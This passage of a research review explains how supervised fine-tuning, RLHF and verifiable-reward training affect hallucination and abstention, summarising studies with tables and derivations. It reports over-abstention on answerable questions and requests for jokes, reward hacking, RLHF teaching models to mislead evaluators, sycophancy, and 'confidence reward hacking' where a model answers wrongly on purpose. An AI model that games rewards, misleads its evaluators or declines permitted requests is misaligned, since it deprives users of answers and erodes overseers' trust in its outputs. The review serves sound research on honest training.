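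One explanation is that base models already have an internal signal for what they know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many directions, each ideally representing one recognizable feature. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about. They found these directions in the base model, but changing the activity along them also changed how often the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism.

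If so, SFT only has to connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know", rather than teach a model to detect its own ignorance, and the connection will work for names that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The multiple-choice experiment by Kang and colleagues also pointed to such a signal. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the directions disrupt attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer. The directions may therefore influence recall as well as the decision to abstain.

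A model can recognize an entity without knowing every fact about it. For example, it may recognize Afonso II but not know who his mother was, and a signal tied to his name would then encourage it to answer. Recall Rewrite and the sampling tests check specific facts, so they can supply abstention targets for such cases. It is less clear whether a model can learn to decline these questions as easily as it learns to decline questions about people it doesn't recognize.

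### Answers lost to abstention

Models trained to abstain can also decline questions they could have answered. Yang and colleagues' ten-sample model declined 16% of the TriviaQA questions it used to get right, and 24% of such questions in a different factual set. On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model abstained on 55 entities, and for 8 of them at least 70% of the ordinary SFT model's claims were true. One of those 8 was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the ordinary model made 21 claims, all supported.

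*Stick to What You Know* also tests the models on mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions in equal numbers. The reported scores imply these rates of abstention:

| Unanswerable questions contain | Unanswerable declined: ordinary SFT | Unanswerable declined: Recall Rewrite | Answerable declined: ordinary SFT | Answerable declined: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 11% | 23% |
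| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Invented nouns in real questions | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

With Recall Rewrite, the model declined more unanswerable questions, but it also declined roughly twice the share of answerable ones. The share of correct decisions rose by only 3 to 4 points on two of the tests and fell by 2 points on the third. Much of the change therefore came from the model abstaining more readily in general. The model might have answered some of the declined questions wrongly, so declining them was not necessarily over-abstention.

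The model even abstained when no facts were needed. It declined 30 of 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions, and most of these asked for things like jokes, poems or riddles. *Stick to What You Know* traces this to errors in the training data, where the rewriter had replaced answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with abstentions. Of the 302 abstentions in the data, 114 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge claims, including 7 that had lost none. The researchers suggest forbidding the rewriter to abstain when it has removed nothing, which would correct those 7. The other 107 would need a stricter definition of when too little of an answer is left.

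## How errors in human preferences and reward models favour false answers

Besides copying errors from the example answers used in SFT, a model can learn errors during RLHF when its own false answers are rewarded. If labellers overlook a false claim, or like how confident it sounds, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. The KL penalty slows this down, but it doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

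### What labellers overlook

Checking whether a claim is true takes more effort than seeing whether an answer is fluent and complete. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how this affects people's ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, and another marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating.

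Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on these ratings would therefore penalize refusals more than false statements. The tasks probably exaggerate the difference, because there is rarely a good reason to refuse to write a product description, whereas abstaining on a factual question can be the right choice.

The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, with scores of 0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their general impression of a text seems to have influenced their judgement of factual errors too. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these texts as containing more factual errors, although an irrelevant text should be no less factual than any other. Hosking and colleagues suspect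 that people first decide whether an answer is good and then judge its details to match.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to tell the models to write either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. They checked a sample of 300 texts themselves for every kind of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors overall, and underestimated it more in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

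Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that people reward a confident tone, because better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with Hosking and colleagues' own checks is stronger evidence, though they acknowledge that these checks were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023. The crowdworkers were not specialists, and the researchers expect trained and properly motivated annotators to make fewer of these mistakes.

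Hosking and colleagues cite two other studies from 2023 with similar findings. In one, by Kabir and others, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. In the other, Sharma and others found that training a model on human preferences can make it more sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness. A sycophantic model agrees with users even when they are wrong, so a false answer can earn approval by repeating the user's mistake.

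### How training amplifies a small preference

Labellers can favour a false answer even if none of them wants one. Suppose they compare a confident false answer with a hedged true one, and 25% of them notice the error and always choose the true answer. The other 75% miss the error and choose the false answer 80% of the time, because it is clearer. With these invented numbers, the false answer wins $0.75 \times 0.8 = 60\%$ of the comparisons.

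Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds of the false answer $F$ against the true answer $T$ become

$$\frac{\pi^*(F)}{\pi^*(T)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(F)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T)} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the model gave the false answer 20% of the time after SFT, the old odds were 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, they rise to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the probability rises to about 94%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of preference, always starting from 20%:

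| Comparisons won by the false answer | False answers after RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | False answers after RLHF, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |

With a weak KL penalty, even a small majority of labellers can shift the model strongly towards the answer they prefer. This helps when labellers are good at spotting errors. If only half of them had missed the error in this example, the false answer would have won 40% of the comparisons, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ would have almost eliminated it.

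The example assumes that the model has only two possible answers. A real model has a huge number, and the probability of each depends on the rewards of all the others, but the ratio between the probabilities of any two still follows the formula. The example also assumes that the reward model learns the labellers' preference exactly and that training reaches the optimum, which it normally doesn't. However, if the reward model learns that labellers prefer confident answers, it may also reward them on new questions where most labellers would have caught the error.

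Asking more people the same question doesn't necessarily help. If five labellers judge independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the false answer, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. Voting reduces random mistakes but strengthens a bias that the voters share. Hosking and colleagues recommend using several annotators and aggregating their judgments carefully, which here would take more than a simple majority vote.

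Evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness in real models is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without this kind of reinforcement learning, sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. RLHF can also teach caution. When asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 warned that doing so might be illegal and suggested buying an alternative, while Command gave a recipe.

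Evidence is stronger for the general claim that optimization exploits errors in reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao and others trained models against one reward model and used a stronger one as a stand-in for human judgement. As training continued, the two reward models' scores diverged. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns higher scores without giving better answers. Reward hacking can take the form of confident false answers or needlessly long ones.

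### Reward models and unfamiliar facts

Even if every labeller were right, a reward model could still make mistakes. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned chat model, so it can't check facts that the chat model never learned. Kang and colleagues tested how reward models score answers to questions about such facts.

The researchers trained reward models on MMLU and TriviaQA questions to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. For unfamiliar questions, one reward model was trained only on correct answers and another only on wrong ones. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly gave high scores to both right and wrong answers, and the second gave low scores to both. These scores were blind guesses, like the answers the researchers had found models giving after SFT.

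The chat model may learn to leave out true claims that the reward model undervalues and to make more claims like the false ones it overvalues. Human preference data could easily cause the reward model to overvalue false claims. If labellers often choose detailed answers, and the details are beyond the reward model's knowledge, it may learn to score unfamiliar details highly whether or not they are true.

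### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) reported that RLHF made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. The tasks included answering questions about long stories and writing computer programs. Wen et al. presented the training as standard practice and concluded that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it.

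Researchers who planned to build on this work later found problems in its code. In the story task, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than an eighth of what the model could read. For most questions, the remaining text didn't contain the information needed to answer. The reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded convincing. When these researchers reran the original code, each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

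They then repeated the training with full stories for both models. They also switched to a newer chat model that could read longer texts, and let it write out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, so the original result depends on the setup, but this doesn't show that the missing text caused it. When the researchers cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The older model or the lack of written reasoning may therefore have contributed to the original result.

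The repeat experiment covered only one of the original paper's three setups and did not include the tests with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The researchers thought this might have inflated the effect there, but doubted that it explained most of it.

Wen and others replied that many reinforcement learning tools shorten texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same. They had withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long source. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. Their critics objected that the paper had not mentioned these choices, and pointed out that judges who couldn't read the story in earlier experiments had other help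 in working out which answer was right.

The original experiment is poor evidence about tasks where the model and the reward model both have the information they need, but it may be more relevant to hallucination. When a user asks about a fact that the chat model never learned, a reward model with the same knowledge can't check the answer, so a persuasive answer may be the easiest way to get a high score. This outcome is not inevitable, because the pattern disappeared with the newer model even when the text was missing.

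### A theory of why false answers persist

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) tries to explain how a model could keep hallucinating even if the reward model prefers true answers. It uses a theory from economics about learners whose assumptions about the world are too simple. The learner in the paper can give a fluent false answer, which the reward model approves with probability $p_F$, or a truthful answer, which it approves with probability $p_T$. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, but assumes that $p_F = \theta$ and $p_T = 1-\theta$ for some number $\theta$. It therefore can't represent a world in which the reward model usually approves both kinds of answer.

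If the learner gives false answers a share $\pi_F$ of the time, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = \pi_F\, p_F + (1-\pi_F)(1-p_T)$$

When $\theta^*$ is above 0.5, the learner estimates that fluent false answers are approved more often, so it gives them. If the reward model approves 80% of truthful answers and 60% of false ones, a learner that gives only false answers has $\theta^* = 0.6$ and continues to give them. One that gives only truthful answers has $\theta^* = 0.2$ and continues to give those. With these approval rates, a learner that starts by giving false answers more than 75% of the time will settle on them, even though the reward model approves truthful answers more often.

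If the reward model approves only 40% of truthful answers and 40% of false ones, the learner keeps switching between them. After a run of false answers it estimates $\theta^* = 0.4$ and switches to truthful ones, and after a run of truthful answers it estimates $\theta^* = 0.6$ and switches back. Truthful answers are the only stable outcome if $p_T > 0.5 > p_F$. For a learner with accurate assumptions, $p_T > p_F$ would be enough.

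These results depend on the learner assuming that the two answers' chances of approval add up to one. That assumption is correct if labellers always compare the two answers with each other, because one wins whenever the other loses. The trap then disappears, and the learner chooses the truthful answer if it wins most comparisons. The theory therefore requires a different kind of feedback, such as labellers approving or disapproving of each answer separately.

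It also needs a learner that forms beliefs in this way, and ordinary RLHF algorithms have no such step. At the RLHF optimum, the answer with the higher reward always becomes more likely relative to the one with the lower reward, regardless of how high or low both rewards are. In GRPO, an answer tends to become more likely if it scores above its group's average, so a 50% approval rate has no special importance.

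Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on models from six families, including small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, without training them. In each round, a model either agreed with a user's factual error or corrected it, and the researchers approved each type of response with a preset probability. The prompt contained the results of the last ten rounds. Over 50 rounds, the models behaved much as predicted. They mostly corrected the user when correcting usually earned approval and agreeing usually did not. They often kept giving the same response when both usually earned approval, and kept switching when neither did.

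The same pattern could also be explained more simply. A model that repeats a response if it usually earns approval, and otherwise switches, would keep giving one response when both do well and alternate when both do badly. The experiment tested sycophancy, and Xu and colleagues apply the theory to hallucination because the mathematics is the same when "agreeing" is replaced with "fluent and false". They recommend changing a model's internal assumptions as well as its rewards, but they have not shown that RLHF produces the assumption their theory requires.

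### Making reward models more cautious

Kang and colleagues propose a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to claims it can't judge. They tested it on biographies and on plots of films and books. They had a model based on Llama 2 7B write answers to the training prompts, and used FActScore to count the true and false claims in each answer. An answer earned 2 points for every true claim and lost 3 for every false one. They trained a reward model, also based on Llama 2 7B, to predict these scores. If the scoring is accurate, adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being true raises the expected score only when $2p > 3(1-p)$, that is, when $p > 0.6$.

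The reward model is conservative because its training answers come from Llama 2 7B itself. When Llama 2 7B has little knowledge of a person, most of its claims about them are false and earn low scores. The reward model has the same knowledge, so it learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. Those answers could include true facts outside Llama 2 7B's knowledge. Such examples teach a reward model to give unfamiliar claims high scores, much as copying a stronger model in SFT can teach a smaller one to guess.

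On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the scores, and the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then used each to train a chat model with PPO. Training with the conservative reward model led to far fewer false claims than training with the standard one, and about as many true claims. It also led to fewer false claims than SFT alone, and at least as many true ones. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model gave details of the setting and characters, some of them wrong. The model trained with conservative rewards described it only as a story about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

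This experiment directly measured factual accuracy, but the training scores came from an automatic fact-checker. If people had supplied the scores and missed most of the false claims, many unfamiliar claims would have received high scores, and the reward model would not have become conservative. The method therefore limits the harm from gaps in a reward model's knowledge but doesn't correct labellers' mistakes. Kang and colleagues tested it on only one small base model and two narrow tasks.

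Other repairs make the reward model estimate how uncertain each score is. One way is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Hahami and colleagues discuss three rules that Coste and others proposed in 2024 for combining the scores. A developer can take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases or approximations of

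$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the different reward models' scores $r$ for one answer. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

In the earlier example, the false answer's reward was 0.41 higher than the true one's. Suppose this difference is an average over several reward models, which all give the true answer the same score but whose scores for the false one have a variance of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the correction takes 0.5 off the false answer's reward, so that answer's probability falls from 20% to about 19%. Without the correction, it would rise to 27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correction is 5 points, because it is larger when the KL penalty is weaker.

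The correction works only if the reward models disagree. If they all learn from labellers who favour confident answers, they may all score the false answer higher by the same margin, leaving little variance to subtract. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others showing that groups of reward models can share failures. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true variance.

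The formula is cautious because it assumes the true reward may be lower than it appears. Hahami and colleagues show that a different treatment of the same uncertainty adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to the reward, which would favour uncertain answers. Their paper is theoretical, and they test neither version. They report that cautious rules reduced reward hacking in experiments by Coste and others, but less reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean fewer false claims.

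Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a single reward model to predict a range of likely scores for each answer. They adjust the width of the ranges on separate data so that a chosen share of the ranges, such as 90%, contain the true score. During GRPO, they multiply the credit that each answer receives by

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

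Here $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ estimates how much the answers in a group really differ in quality, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}$ is larger for answers with wider ranges. If the two are equal, the answer receives half the credit. If the noise is nine times the signal, it receives a tenth.

They illustrate the problem with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so ordinary GRPO slightly discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one. If the bad answer's range is wide enough, the new weight removes most of its credit. But the method still compares every answer with the unweighted average of 9, so training would continue to discourage the good answer. The weight also only shrinks an answer's credit towards zero, so an uncertain false claim with a high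 score would have less influence on training, but the model would not learn to avoid it. The correction that Hahami and colleagues describe could teach the model to avoid such claims.

Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking and improves the trained model, but their experiments test only how well the reward model predicts scores in three existing datasets. They compared methods on the half of the answers for which each method estimated the least uncertainty. The new method explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness scores in one dataset, against 53% for the best alternative. In the other two, it explained 79% of the variation in overall quality (against 77%) and 98.5% of the variation in severity of harm (against 95.5%). None of these tests measures factual accuracy. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of RLHF training to future work, and warn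 that the uncertainty estimates may become less reliable if the chat model's answers differ greatly from the calibration data.

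## Rewards for guessing and rewards for admitting ignorance

Learned reward models make mistakes partly because people overlook false claims. RLVR avoids this by scoring answers with an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key. But even an error-free check can teach a model to guess if it gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that can't tell which of 50 queens was the mother of Afonso II still earns 0.02 points on average by naming one at random. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of score, whatever a test-taker believes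 about the right answer.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, for some number $t$ between 0 and 1, while abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only then. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should abstain. In general, a penalty of $\lambda$ points gives a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Scores of +1, 0 and −1 therefore give a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

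In a post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points. With a penalty of one point, both models score below zero, so each would have done better by answering no questions. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that their rewards caused the difference in results.

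### Training on right and wrong alone

RLVR often uses the same right-or-wrong score as its training reward. With GRPO, each answer $i$ in a group then receives the credit

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. With rewards of 1 and 0, the right answer receives a credit of about +2.6, and each of the other seven receives about −0.4. Training makes the right answer more likely, even if it was a lucky guess, and discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the false answers. If none of the eight answers is right, all the rewards are equal and the group has no effect. Abstentions can therefore lose credit under this reward but never gain any.

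Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including competition problems from which OpenAI's o3-mini had removed a necessary fact. In one, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem says the integers start at 1. Without that fact there are many possible solutions, but a model trained only on correctness assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

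All four models abstained less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, the models declined at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes two other studies with similar results. Kirichenko and others compared two pairs of models on 20 datasets and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Yin and others gave models requests for which they had no suitable tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. After reinforcement learning for reasoning, the models tried to use nonexistent tools more often, and the rate rose with their training reward. This happened even when the training data consisted of school mathematics problems that involved no tools. But the rate also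 rose when the researchers only prompted a model to reason, without further training, so the reward can't explain the whole effect.

Other results seem to contradict these. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, and Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with a right-or-wrong reward. In some tests the share of wrong answers rose, and in others it fell:

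| Study, model and test | Correct, before → after | Abstained, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7% → 56.3% | 6.0% → 0% | 55.3% → 43.7% |
| Gao and colleagues: Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0% → 37.0% | 32.5% → 0% | 44.5% → 63.0% |
| Wei and colleagues: Llama, four tests with search results | 37.7% → 52.2% | 8.2% → 0.1% | 54.1% → 47.7% |
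| Wei and colleagues: Llama, four tests from memory | 32.1% → 36.7% | 14.8% → 0% | 53.1% → 63.3% |
| Wei and colleagues: Qwen, four tests with search results | 38.6% → 47.9% | 14.9% → 2.0% | 46.5% → 50.1% |
| Wei and colleagues: Qwen, four tests from memory | 22.7% → 28.6% | 15.9% → 0.8% | 61.4% → 70.6% |

Correctness-only training nearly eliminates abstentions in every row. It also makes the models more accurate, so wrong answers increase only if a model loses more abstentions than it gains right answers. In Gao and colleagues' study, Llama's abstentions fell by 6 points and its right answers rose by nearly 18, so it made fewer errors. Qwen had many more abstentions to lose. Gao and colleagues also trained on questions from the same dataset as the test, which may have made the gains unusually large. When Wei and colleagues tested Llama on Natural Questions without search results, its errors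 rose from 49.2% to 52.6%. The effect of correctness-only training on the number of false statements therefore depends on how much the model can improve.

### A separate score for abstention

The simplest fix is to score an abstention above a wrong answer. TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. In the group of eight described above, the mean reward becomes −0.375, and the credit is about +2.0 for the right answer, +0.5 for each abstention and −0.9 for each wrong answer.

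Under this reward, abstentions gain credit if a group has more wrong answers than right ones, and lose credit if it has more right ones. The other answers in the group thus serve as an estimate of the model's chance of being right, and GRPO compares that estimate with 50%. (Wei and colleagues write that abstention loses credit whenever the group contains a right answer, but according to their formula this is true only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.)

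When the models answered the four tests from memory, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. Wei and colleagues also tried a form of R-Tuning, the SFT method for teaching abstention. They replaced a target answer with "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. This left Qwen with 11.3% wrong answers, about as few as TruthRL, but only 9.8% right answers, about half as many as TruthRL's reinforcement learning preserved.

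These are large reductions, but a model that always abstains would score 0 under this reward. Per 100 questions answered from memory, the trained Qwen scored 5.7 points and the trained Llama 10.5. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, both scored below zero because they still answered too many questions.

### Raising the penalty

A penalty of one point is too low for many uses. Few patients would want a medical model to answer whenever it was 51% sure. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested penalties from 0 to 20 in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles in which it had to work out which of five to seven islanders always tell the truth and which always lie.

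Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% of its answers were wrong, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of the easier puzzles but still on over 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle and did not start answering again.

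Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5 4B, on competition mathematics. Some figures in this table are calculated from the rates that they report:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 89% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and reduced right answers by about one per 100 questions. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 but also about 25 right ones, or 7 for each error avoided. This is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but it would be a poor choice for a homework helper. Mohamadi and colleagues scored the logic models under different penalties, and no model was best under all of them.

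### Too much abstention and too little

These rewards can teach a model to abstain before it has learned to solve the problems, as happened with the model that abstained on everything. With a penalty of 20, answering is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 95% chance of being right, and early in training it may be below that on almost every question. Once it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, so GRPO gives the model no signal to learn from.

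Gao and colleagues found that the milder reward of +1, 0 and −1 can also cause this, and call it the "abstention trap". Most of the groups that affected how often a model learned to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such groups, abstentions always receive positive credit. If the habit of abstaining spreads to other questions, the model starts declining some that it could have answered or learned to answer. After training on Natural Questions with this reward, Qwen abstained on 83% of the test questions, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

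Their repair, KARL, changes the score for abstention from one question to the next:

| | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one answer in the group is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No answer in the group is right | (none occurs) | +1 | −1 |

Training has two stages. In the first, some questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so for those questions, groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. The rest use the rewards in the table above, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, all questions use the table's rewards, and the model learns to abstain on the ones it still gets wrong every time.

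For Llama, the two methods gave these results:

| Test | TruthRL: correct | TruthRL: wrong | KARL: correct | KARL: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 11.5% | 42.7% | 16.7% |
| TriviaQA | 61.4% | 6.3% | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.7% | 9.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) | 71.9% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.9% |

KARL gives more right answers and more wrong ones on every test. On Natural Questions, it has the better total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 points. On BioASQ, it has the better score for penalties up to about 3.4 points.

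The extra errors probably come from KARL's lenient test of what a model knows. Like the test that Yang and colleagues used, it requires only one right answer in a group, so a model can pass with a lucky guess. When that happens, KARL penalizes abstaining as much as a false statement, even if the model would be wrong nine times out of ten.

A model can also abstain too rarely to learn from these rewards, as Goldberg warned. If it abstains once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain an abstention, so even a large reward for abstaining will rarely apply.

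The fix Shi and colleagues propose seems to have run into this problem. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for abstaining on them. The share of unanswerable competition problems declined rose from 1% to 73% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics declined only 1%, and it learned to abstain reliably only when they raised the share of unanswerable training problems to 30%. This would be expected if the model almost never sampled an abstention, but they don't report how often it did.

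Their method lowers accuracy somewhat. Three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and most other losses were 5 points or less. Errors in the data may explain part of the loss. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable. The abstention also spread to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct went from declining 9% of them to 99%. However, all the answerable test questions were about mathematics, so the model may just have learned to decline unfamiliar kinds of question.

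This reward also leaves the original incentive to guess in place. It teaches a model to recognize defective questions, but an abstention and a wrong answer both still earn 0 on an answerable problem, so a model that doesn't know the answer does better by guessing.

### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer every question and state how confident it is, which lets each user choose a threshold. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and others proposed in 2025, trains a model to do this. It combines the right-or-wrong reward with the Brier rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts. If the stated confidence is $c$, a right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. For a model with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

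$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $c = p$. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.49 if it reports 70% confidence, 0.45 if it reports 50% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. When $c = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also gains by becoming more accurate.

The reward is closely related to the penalties for abstention. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that averaging over many thresholds can produce such rewards. Stating 70% confidence is then equivalent to answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every higher one. If each threshold $t$ has a weight of $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly the RLCR reward.

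A badly chosen confidence reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a developer uses the Brier rule alone, so that a right answer earns $-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence earns −0.25. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it earns 0, the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The user loses answers that could have been right, though someone who reads the confidence figure may not be deceived.

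Adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if the reward is large enough relative to the calibration penalty. RLCR weights the two equally, which is just sufficient. If the Brier penalty counted double, an honest answer would have an expected reward of $2p^2 - p$. This is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever it is less than 50% sure. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, is unsafe at any weight when added to a fixed reward for correctness, because a deliberate error then has a higher expected reward than an honest answer on questions the model is very unlikely to get right.

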